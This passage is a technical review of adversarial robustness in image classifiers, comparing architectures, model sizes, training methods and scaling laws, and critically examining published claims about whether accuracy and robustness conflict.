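The controlled studies disagree about some components. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation harms robustness on CIFAR-10 unless a shortcut bypasses it, whereas Peng and colleagues found that it helps on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio, which sets how much squeeze-and-excitation compresses the channel information. A ratio of 4 worked well for them, while the earlier study used 16. But in their own tests on WideResNets, squeeze-and-excitation reduced robustness only at ratios above 32, so a ratio of 16 should still have helped. Something else,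 perhaps the training settings, must account for part of the disagreement.

### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

ARES-Bench has the widest range of adversarially trained ImageNet networks for comparing very different architectures. The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for 12 networks they trained themselves, tested with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
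|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 67.0 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 66 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| ViT-S | 21 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 83 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-S | 47 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| Swin-B | 84 | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| Swin-L | 187 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

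Architecture and size both make a large difference to robust accuracy. Among networks with about 84 million parameters, ViT-B reaches 49.7%, ConvNeXt-B 56.8% and Swin-B 57.3%. The smallest vision transformer beats ResNet-50 by almost ten points with slightly fewer parameters. Within the plain ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin families, every increase in size raises robust accuracy, and ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 by 12.6 points. Adversarially trained networks in the same family therefore differ in robustness, whereas Su and colleagues reported similar robustness within families of networks with standard training.

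The Wide ResNet-50 fits the pattern from CIFAR-10. It has more parameters than ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but is less robust than both, so depth seems to improve a ResNet's robustness more than width does.

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers are clearly more robust here. Swin scores 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than ConvNeXt, but the standard error of a single score on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. Both models score far higher than the ResNets and the original vision transformers. Liu and colleagues therefore credit features that newer designs share: splitting the input into patches, using larger filters, and having fewer activation and normalisation layers.

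The fixed-size tests give this explanation little support. In the ResNet-50 experiments, Peng and colleagues found that cutting the input into patches raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points, but an ordinary convolutional input with slower downsampling raised it by 2.5 points. Reducing the activation layers in each block from three to one lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 24.8%, while removing one normalisation layer raised it by about a point. Larger filters helped, but they tripled the number of parameters. These features could still work better together in a ConvNeXt than one at a time in a ResNet, but nobody has shown that they explain the lead.

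A simpler explanation is that the newer networks had better training. Liu and colleagues tested several training techniques on Swin-S. Its robust accuracy was 48.7% without any of them. Random changes to the training images raised it to 49.7%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised it to 54.9%. Softened labels and averaged parameters brought it to the 55.6% in the table. Liu and colleagues say that some of the techniques don't suit older networks such as ResNets, so the ResNets were probably trained without them. If so, the fairer comparison is 48.7% for Swin-S against 46.7% for ResNet-152, which narrows the gap from about nine points to two.

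Results for the same architecture also differ widely between groups. *RobArch* lists an adversarially trained Swin-B from another group with a robust accuracy of 38.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The Swin-B in ARES-Bench reaches 57.3% against the same attack and budget. This gap of almost 19 points is too large to be explained by different test images, which the two groups may have used. It is also larger than any gap between architectures of similar size in the table, so comparisons of networks from different sources are very unreliable evidence about architecture. RobustART's aligned training recipes reduce this problem but leave some networks undertrained.

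### Fine-tuning networks that already exist

Few people train a network adversarially from scratch. Someone with a small dataset usually fine-tunes a network instead, which means continuing to train one that others have pre-trained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks in this setting, on six datasets of subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite pictures. It uses two loss functions and three fine-tuning methods, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The networks come in three sizes: 5 to 10 million parameters, 25 to 30 million, and 80 to 90 million.

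All the fine-tuning used attacks at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The evaluation measured accuracy on unmodified images, under AutoAttack in the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms, and on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. The best large network averaged 66% accuracy across these five conditions and six datasets, compared with 55% for the best medium network and 53% for the best small one.

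The winners in each size group differ in design and pre-training, so a cleaner comparison is between two ConvNeXt networks that had the same kind of pre-training and the same loss function. The medium one averaged 50% and the large one 66%. This is a large benefit from size within a single family, though only part of the gap concerns adversarial robustness, because the scores also include results on unmodified and blurred pictures.

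Size helped less with adversarial pre-training than with ordinary supervised pre-training. Among networks with supervised pre-training, the large ones scored 43% higher on average than the medium ones, measured relative to the midpoint of the two averages. Among networks with adversarial pre-training, they scored only 12% higher. The medium networks in that group already did well, which left less room for improvement.

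In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the best network on every dataset was convolutional, even though the comparison included several transformers of the same size. This contradicts the ARES-Bench ranking, where Swin, a transformer, came first. However, Swin's lead over the convolutional networks was small, and the *Guide* tuned the learning rate and similar settings separately for each configuration. Whether transformers or convolutional networks come first seems to depend on the training as much as on the architecture.

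### The leaderboard as a set of natural experiments

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard contains groups of entries that differ mainly in one respect. One group consists of four ResNets of different sizes, all trained with the same method and a million synthetic images. The table lists their best known robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions, approximate) | Robust accuracy (%) |
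|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 | 56.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 | 60.73 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 | 64.58 |

The gain per doubling of the parameter count falls from about 2.4 points in the first step to 1.2 in the second and 0.6 in the third. All four networks use similar blocks, so this is good evidence that size helps when there is enough data, but by less as the networks grow.

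Changes to training alone can have a larger effect than any of these steps. The WideResNet-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard. Later training methods raised the same architecture to more than 57% without extra data, a gain of 13 points.

Huang, Wang and colleagues found the same order of importance in a single study. Their WideResNet with 66.5 million parameters reached 49.2% robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and 51.8% with TRADES. With half a million additional images and a training method that uses them, it reached 61.0%. Moving capacity out of the last stage added 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the training method.

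Among reasonably good modern networks on CIFAR-10, training and data have mattered more than architecture or size. Architecture matters most when one of the designs is poor, like VGG-11, and size matters most when the network is small or the dataset is large. The 2018 conclusion is right that parameter count is a bad guide for comparing different architecture families, but wrong if it means that making a given network larger hardly helps.

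### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how far this growth can go. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that relate robustness on CIFAR-10 to network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. Experimenters can use these formulas to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training.

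By this standard, earlier record holders had used their computation inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying a picture. Their best network scores 73.71% on the leaderboard, about three points above the previous record.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will grow slowly and then level off at about 90%. Getting much beyond 74% by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. These predictions are uncertain because they extend far beyond the measured range, where the curve could have a different shape. A new training method could also change the curve.

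Bartoldson and colleagues found a separate reason to expect a ceiling there when they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimated from the answers that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the alterations had made the original label wrong, because a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a blurry animal in a 32-by-32-pixel image look like a different animal. A network that gives the new label is then arguably right, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

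The study was small, so the exact figure for people is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a budget of 8/255 does not preserve the true label for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 pictures, as is usually assumed. A network with 74% robust accuracy, which is 26 points below 100%, would then be only about 16 points below human performance.

### Size and robustness in language models

Results for language models are similar. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares 33 language models and defences by how often 18 kinds of attack get them to produce harmful output. The success rate had no clear relation to size within model families, but it differed greatly between families. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the differences between families to training data and methods. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models of many sizes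 on classification tasks. Larger models were not consistently more robust without safety training. During adversarial training, they needed fewer examples but more computation than smaller models to reach a given level of robustness.

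## The 2018 relation between accuracy and distortion

Besides their conclusion about architecture, Su and colleagues concluded that accurate networks are easier to fool than inaccurate ones. They expressed this as a formula that predicts a network's average distortion from its clean accuracy. For l-infinity distortion, which they measured with I-FGSM and random target labels, the formula is

$$\text{distortion} = \big[2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\big]\times 10^{-2}.$$

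AlexNet's accuracy is 56.9%, so its error rate is 0.431, whose natural logarithm is −0.84. The formula gives (−2.44 + 6.2)/100, or about 0.038. For NASNet, with an accuracy of 82.7%, it gives about 0.011. In an ordinary image file, these distortions are changes of about 10 and 3 steps out of 255.

Each halving of the error rate lowers the predicted distortion by 2.9 × ln 2 / 100, or about 0.020. For example, the prediction falls from 0.035 at an error rate of 40% to 0.015 at 20%. Su and colleagues describe this drop as roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion, which suggests that they measured about 0.033 for AlexNet, somewhat below the line.

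They fitted the same kind of formula to the l2 distortions from C&W and to the CLEVER scores. In the table, $e$ is the error rate.

| Measure | Fitted formula | AlexNet | NASNet | Accuracy at which the formula reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity distortion | (2.9 ln $e$ + 6.2) × 10⁻² | 0.038 | 0.011 | 88.2% |
| l2 distortion, adjusted for image size | (1.1 ln $e$ + 2.1) × 10⁻⁵ | 11.7 millionths | 1.7 millionths | 85.2% |
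| CLEVER score | (4.6 ln $e$ + 12.5) × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 millionths | 4.4 millionths | 93.4% |

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the l2 distortion, but for NASNet its formula gives more than twice the C&W value. Either CLEVER overestimates the bound, as it did in earlier tests, or Su and colleagues adjusted the two measures differently for image size.

### Six networks out of 18

Su and colleagues fitted the formula to only six of their 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG 16, VGG 19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six form the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and distortion.

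A line through a frontier slopes down whatever the relation between accuracy and robustness in general. If the more accurate of two networks also took more distortion to fool, it would beat the other on both measures, and the other would not be on the frontier. Five invented networks show how misleading this can be:

| Accuracy | Distortion | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.010 | No |
| 65% | 0.020 | No |
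| 70% | 0.015 | No |
| 75% | 0.030 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.025 | Yes |

More accurate networks are generally more robust here, but a line through the two frontier networks shows robustness falling as accuracy rises.

The number of networks on the frontier is better evidence of a trade-off than the frontier's slope. If accuracy and distortion were unrelated, 18 networks would put 3.5 on the frontier on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/18), and six or more about 8% of the time. Six is therefore weak evidence of a real trade-off, and weaker still because networks from the same family, such as the two VGG networks, aren't independent. Those two differ by only 0.4 points of accuracy and are almost a single data point.

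A frontier also describes only the best networks at each level of accuracy, and a typical network can be far below it. MobileNet-0.50-160 was one of the most vulnerable networks in the study, although the formula gives 0.036 for its listed accuracy of 59.1%, nearly as much as for AlexNet. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks, although the formula predicts that the smallest MobileNet, the least accurate, would be more robust.

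Su and colleagues suggest that designers compare new networks with the frontier. This is reasonable, since a network above it combines accuracy and robustness better than the 2018 networks did. But the frontier doesn't show that making a particular network more accurate will make it less robust.

### Shared pictures and unlikely labels

When the comparison uses only the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly, accurate networks are no longer tested on harder pictures than the others. The l2 formula then becomes (9.0 ln $e$ + 17.3) × 10⁻⁶. Its slope is about a fifth smaller than in the main results, so the choice of pictures explains only a small part of the l2 trend.

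When Su and colleagues repeated the attacks with the least likely label as the target, the l2 formula became (1.5 ln $e$ + 2.7) × 10⁻⁵, which is steeper than the formula for random targets.

The paper gives the same l-infinity formula, (4.3 ln $e$ + 8.5) × 10⁻², for both checks, although the pictures and targets differ, so one of the two may be a misprint. Both checks also fit only the networks on the frontier, so they don't show whether the relation holds for the others.

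### Where the line has to bend

The l-infinity formula can't hold at high accuracy. It gives a distortion of 0.015 at an error rate of 20% but −0.005 at 10%, and a distortion can't be negative. Even an average distortion of zero would require every correctly classified picture to lie exactly where the label changes.

The most accurate network tested in *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) is a large vision transformer called EVA. Its ImageNet accuracy of 89.57% is beyond the zero points of both the l-infinity and l2 formulas. The l2 zero point is imprecise because the published coefficients have only two digits, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 83% to 87%. The CLEVER formula still gives EVA a positive score, of about 2 millionths.

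Although a straight line fails, the trend could still hold if distortion keeps falling as accuracy rises, along a curve that flattens out above zero. Testing this requires newer networks.

### Accuracy and robustness in newer networks

Among newer networks with standard training, accuracy doesn't reliably predict fragility, although some of the ARES-Bench curves that Liu and colleagues measured fit the 2018 pattern. The transformers whose accuracy fell quickly, Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24, have clean accuracies between 82% and 84%, while ViT-L, whose accuracy fell more slowly, has a clean accuracy of 75.2%.

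Networks do not always follow this pattern when they are pre-trained, because pre-training can raise accuracy while making a network either more or less robust. Pre-training ViT-L on the larger ImageNet-21K collection raises its clean accuracy to 85.8% and makes it the most robust of the ARES-Bench networks that were not adversarially trained. The same pre-training raises Swin-B's accuracy from 83.4% to 85.1% but makes it less robust.

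Networks with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in robustness. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares ResNet-50, which has a clean accuracy of 76.9%, with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, robust accuracy was 17.8% for ResNet-50 and 22.1% for DeiT-S. Both fell to zero at a budget of 4/255.

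*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a larger gap at the same budget of 0.001, with 55.4% for ViT-S/16 and at most 30.0% for the convolutional networks. Extra data doesn't always help either, since convolutional networks pre-trained on datasets larger than ImageNet-21K did no better than a plain ResNet-18.

Linsley and colleagues provide the broadest evidence against the 2018 trend. They tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using an untargeted PGD attack and a binary search for the smallest l2 distortion that fooled each network. More accurate networks generally took more distortion to fool. The rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean that ranking the networks by accuracy and by distortion gave the same order.

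Several features of the test favour accurate networks:

- The published algorithm doesn't leave out misclassified pictures, which would count as almost zero distortion. If two networks were equally hard to fool on the pictures they got right, one with 85% accuracy would score 21% higher than one with 70%.
- Each network used its own input size, with no correction to the l2 norm. The same change per colour value gives EVA, at 336 pixels wide, a distortion 1.5 times that of a network at 224 pixels.
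- The attack took only three steps, so it may have missed much closer adversarial examples on some networks.

The first two biases together amount to less than a factor of two. In the 2018 l-infinity formula, distortion falls almost fourfold between 70% and 85% accuracy, so these biases are probably too small to hide such a steep decline.

The weak attack is a more serious concern. Linsley and colleagues found that EVA was about as hard to fool as their adversarially trained ResNet-50s, whereas Liu and colleagues, using AutoAttack, found that networks without adversarial training were clearly less robust than those with it. Linsley and colleagues also ran C&W on 100 of the networks and 100 pictures, and its distortions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those from PGD. They report a correlation of 0.72 for l-infinity attacks too, but they describe it as the correlation with accuracy in the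 main text and as the correlation between l-infinity and l2 distortions in the appendix.

### Any wrong label or one particular label

The attack's goal may explain much of the conflict. Su and colleagues based their formulas on targeted attacks, while Linsley and colleagues accepted any wrong label. Weng and colleagues measured C&W distortions on MobileNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 that show how much the goal can matter. Su and colleagues list accuracies of 70.9%, 75.6% and 78.0% for the corresponding networks.

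Distortion rises with accuracy when the target is the second most likely label, which is usually among the easiest wrong labels to reach, and falls with accuracy when the target is the least likely label. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but the 2018 and 2023 results both fit this pattern.

The size of the distortions also suggests that the 2018 formula mostly measures how hard it is to reach a particular label. At ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.9%, the formula gives an l-infinity distortion of about 0.02, but an untargeted attack with a budget of 0.001 fools ResNet-50 on about three quarters of the images it classifies correctly.

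### What else could produce the 2018 pattern

Su and colleagues explain the relation by proposing that accurate networks are more sensitive to small differences. They were responding to Stock and Cisse, who had reached a different conclusion about accuracy and robustness in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017). Stock and Cisse attacked pictures from 20 classes at a fixed strength and asked people whether the network's new label was still relevant to the picture. By that standard, mistaking one dog breed for another is a minor failure, whereas Su and colleagues measure only the distortion needed to change the label.

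Su and colleagues argue that the two conclusions are compatible. A network that learns to separate similar dog breeds becomes more accurate, but a smaller change to an image may then be enough to make the network mistake one breed for another.

This explanation doesn't fit their measurements very well. Only 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a random target for a picture of a dog is another breed about 12% of the time. The least likely label is almost always unrelated to the correct one, yet the l2 trend was steeper for those targets. Sensitivity to similar classes should matter most when the target is the runner-up label, but the most accurate of the three networks was the hardest to fool in that case.

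Another possible cause is input resolution. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start with a single unit that adds up $d$ weighted input values. Standard initialisation gives the weights a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the unit's output in the same range however many inputs it has. An attack that changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the most damaging direction then moves the output by about

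$$d \times \epsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

A picture twice as wide and tall has four times as many values, so the same change per value has twice the effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a version of this for many common networks before training. To test whether this held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by copying pixels, from 32 pixels across to as many as 256, and trained networks with equal parameter counts on each size. Vulnerability grew with resolution, while accuracy stayed the same.

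Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found the same tendency when the larger pictures contained real detail instead of copied pixels. They shrank large pictures to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks for each size. Fooling the networks generally took a smaller mean squared change per value at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the pictures or the networks cause this.

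In the 2018 study, AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide and NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide. Under the square-root rule, this difference should make NASNet about 1.5 times as easy to fool, but the l-infinity formula gives a factor of 3.4. Resolution could therefore explain part of the gap, but not why the MobileNets were so vulnerable, since none of them takes larger images than AlexNet.

Training the same architecture for longer can also make it more accurate but less robust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, trained a GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data instead of one. Clean accuracy rose from 67.7% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy under PGD fell from 10.6% to 0.1%. Two other networks showed the same overall change on CIFAR-10. Results on MNIST were mixed, and a ResNet became more robust with longer training.

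Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could raise accuracy somewhat but severely damaged robustness. If the developers of the later ImageNet networks pushed training further to gain the last few points of accuracy, this could have contributed to the 2018 slope. Nobody has tested this by retraining the 18 networks with a common recipe.

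Publication year is almost impossible to separate from accuracy along the frontier. The six networks date from 2012 (AlexNet), 2014 (both VGGs), 2016 (ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and 2017 (NASNet), and accuracy rises at each date. Any change in design or training over those five years could therefore look like an effect of accuracy. MobileNet-0.50-160 is an exception. It dates from 2017, but its listed accuracy is only two points above AlexNet's. Its vulnerability suggests that something other than accuracy had changed since 2012.

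## Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Su and colleagues compared different networks with standard training and concluded that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. Accuracy and robustness can also rise together across networks, even when making a given network robust lowers its clean accuracy. Among the 12 ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained for ARES-Bench, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust. ResNet-50 had the lowest clean and robust accuracy, and Swin-L had the highest of both. But adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of every architecture that they also tested with standard training, including ResNet-50, which fell from 75.9% to 66.1%.

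### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ other values follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

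With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore makes the classifier rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 doesn't affect its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has a clean and robust accuracy of 95%.

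Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any budget of at least $2\eta$, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

In about 50 of every 1,000 examples, the reliable feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. In the other 950, the reliable feature points to the right label, but an attack can make the weak features point to the wrong one. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have for the opposite label, so the classifier can't distinguish these 950 attacked examples from the 50 ordinary ones. In both cases the features conflict, and the classifier's prediction has to follow either the reliable feature or the weak ones.

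If the classifier follows the reliable feature a fifth of the time, it gets 10 of the 50 ordinary examples wrong and 190 of the 950 attacked ones right. A clean accuracy of 99% allows only 10 errors in 1,000, so robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. The limit rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. More training data doesn't help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

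Su and colleagues cite this result as a technical explanation of the trend they found in 2018, but it explains that trend poorly. A classifier that averages only 2,500 of the weak features is right 93% of the time instead of 99.9%, but the average change needed to fool it is almost the same, 0.033 instead of 0.030. The theorem limits how robust an accurate classifier can be, but it doesn't imply that the less accurate of two classifiers with standard training is much harder to fool.

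Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence that real data resemble the example. On MNIST, a linear classifier with standard training gave weight even to features only weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. Standard training on the more informative features alone also produced a robust classifier. But a linear classifier of handwritten digits is very different from a deep network that classifies photographs.

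### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack within the budget to succeed. The table shows both errors for four CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from their RobustBench scores at 8/255. All figures are percentages.

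| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 5.2 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 12.9 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 15.1 | 31.8 | 46.9 |
| WideResNet-94-16, top of the leaderboard | 6.3 | 20.0 | 26.3 |

Zhang and colleagues give a simple case in which natural error and robust error conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its output.

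TRADES, their training method, reduces both errors at once and has a setting for how much each one matters. In practice, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, the part concerned with robustness compares two of the network's own predictions. In simplified form, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(F(x),\,F(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

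Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The loss $J$ penalises wrong answers on the original picture, and the term containing $D$ penalises changes in the answer when the picture changes slightly. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping the answer stable. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares the answer on the altered picture with the correct label.

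Raising $\beta$ lowers clean accuracy more on some datasets than on others. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared values of 1 and 6. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes, the larger value reduced clean accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9% and raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 79.9% to 82.1%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.5%, while robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 48.6%.

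### The argument from separated classes

The stripes cause a conflict because inputs with different labels are closer together than the attack can reach. Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens in real datasets. For every training and test picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest l-infinity distance between two training pictures with different labels. The smallest distances from test pictures to training pictures were slightly larger. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

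| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual budget | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

These figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In all four datasets, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget.

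Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change of less than $r$. This classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. Suppose the classes in CIFAR-10 really are 0.212 apart and an attacker moves a picture by 0.031. The altered picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

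"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The theorem does not cover the example of Tsipras and colleagues, whose two classes overlap because normal distributions are unbounded. That example also requires a perturbation budget large enough to reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, while the usual budgets are small compared with the distances between classes in the table.

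The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only the pictures in each dataset, whereas the proof's assumption must hold for every picture that could belong to a class. Even a dataset with random labels would pass the test, as long as no two of its pictures were nearly identical. As Bartoldson and colleagues found, a change within 8/255 sometimes turns a picture into something people would put in another class, even if no such picture is in the dataset.

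The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible member of each class. A practical version can only compare a new picture with the training pictures. Such nearest-neighbour classifiers reach a clean accuracy of only about 35% on CIFAR-10, according to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023).

Separation therefore leaves the observed loss of accuracy unexplained. Yang and colleagues found a clue by comparing training and test results. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training pictures and 43.5% on the test pictures. Its clean accuracy fell from 99.8% to 83.5%, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points for standard training. The network could fit the training pictures robustly, but much of what it learned didn't carry over to new ones.

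Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES at $\beta = 6$, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but didn't improve robust accuracy.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. One way to use more data is robust self-training, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines with TRADES. A standard network labels extra pictures, and a new network learns to give the same labels to both the original and altered versions.

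The two theoretical positions are closer than they appear. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a real dataset. They add that networks might still get their accuracy from features that an attacker can easily change, and would lose some of it if training stopped them from using those features. A perfect classifier would also be of little use if it couldn't be learned from 50,000 training images.

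### The measured cost

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of robust models but not that of comparable standard models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added the standard models' accuracy for comparison with 186 robust models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best standard network |
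|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The last column greatly overstates how much accuracy networks lose by being robust, because the best standard networks often have different designs and were trained on far more data. The matched comparison is better, but for 94 of its 184 matches, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the architecture and used that of a related one as a "proxy", such as WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

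The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain an error. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy, so the proxy's accuracy must be 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is therefore a better estimate than 17.5 points, although it comes from only ten models. Some of the figure captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, while the tables give an average of 87.5%.

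Other features of the comparison probably make the loss of accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the robust models for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 used extra training data, and many others used synthetic images, while the matched standard networks generally had neither. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel also chose standard networks trained with an older recipe over more accurate versions trained with a newer one.

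ARES-Bench provides a check on the ImageNet figure. For 11 architectures, it includes both a model with plain standard training and one that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained at 4/255. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by an average of 6.8 points, with losses ranging from 2.4 for ViT-B to 11.4 for Wide ResNet-50. ViT-B loses little partly because its clean accuracy starts low, at 75.8% with standard training on ImageNet alone, compared with 84.6% after pre-training on more images.

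Robust models still lose some clean accuracy, but both clean and robust accuracy have risen over time. In 2018, the network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10. The current leader on RobustBench, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Its clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the leaderboard's standard WideResNet-28-10, but it is a much larger network and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

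Extra training data can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Two entries from the same 2020 paper use a WideResNet-70-16. The one trained without extra data has a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with it has 91.10% and 65.87%. Extra images couldn't have improved both scores if the classes had set the limit. The improvement fits the view that robust training needs more data than standard training does.

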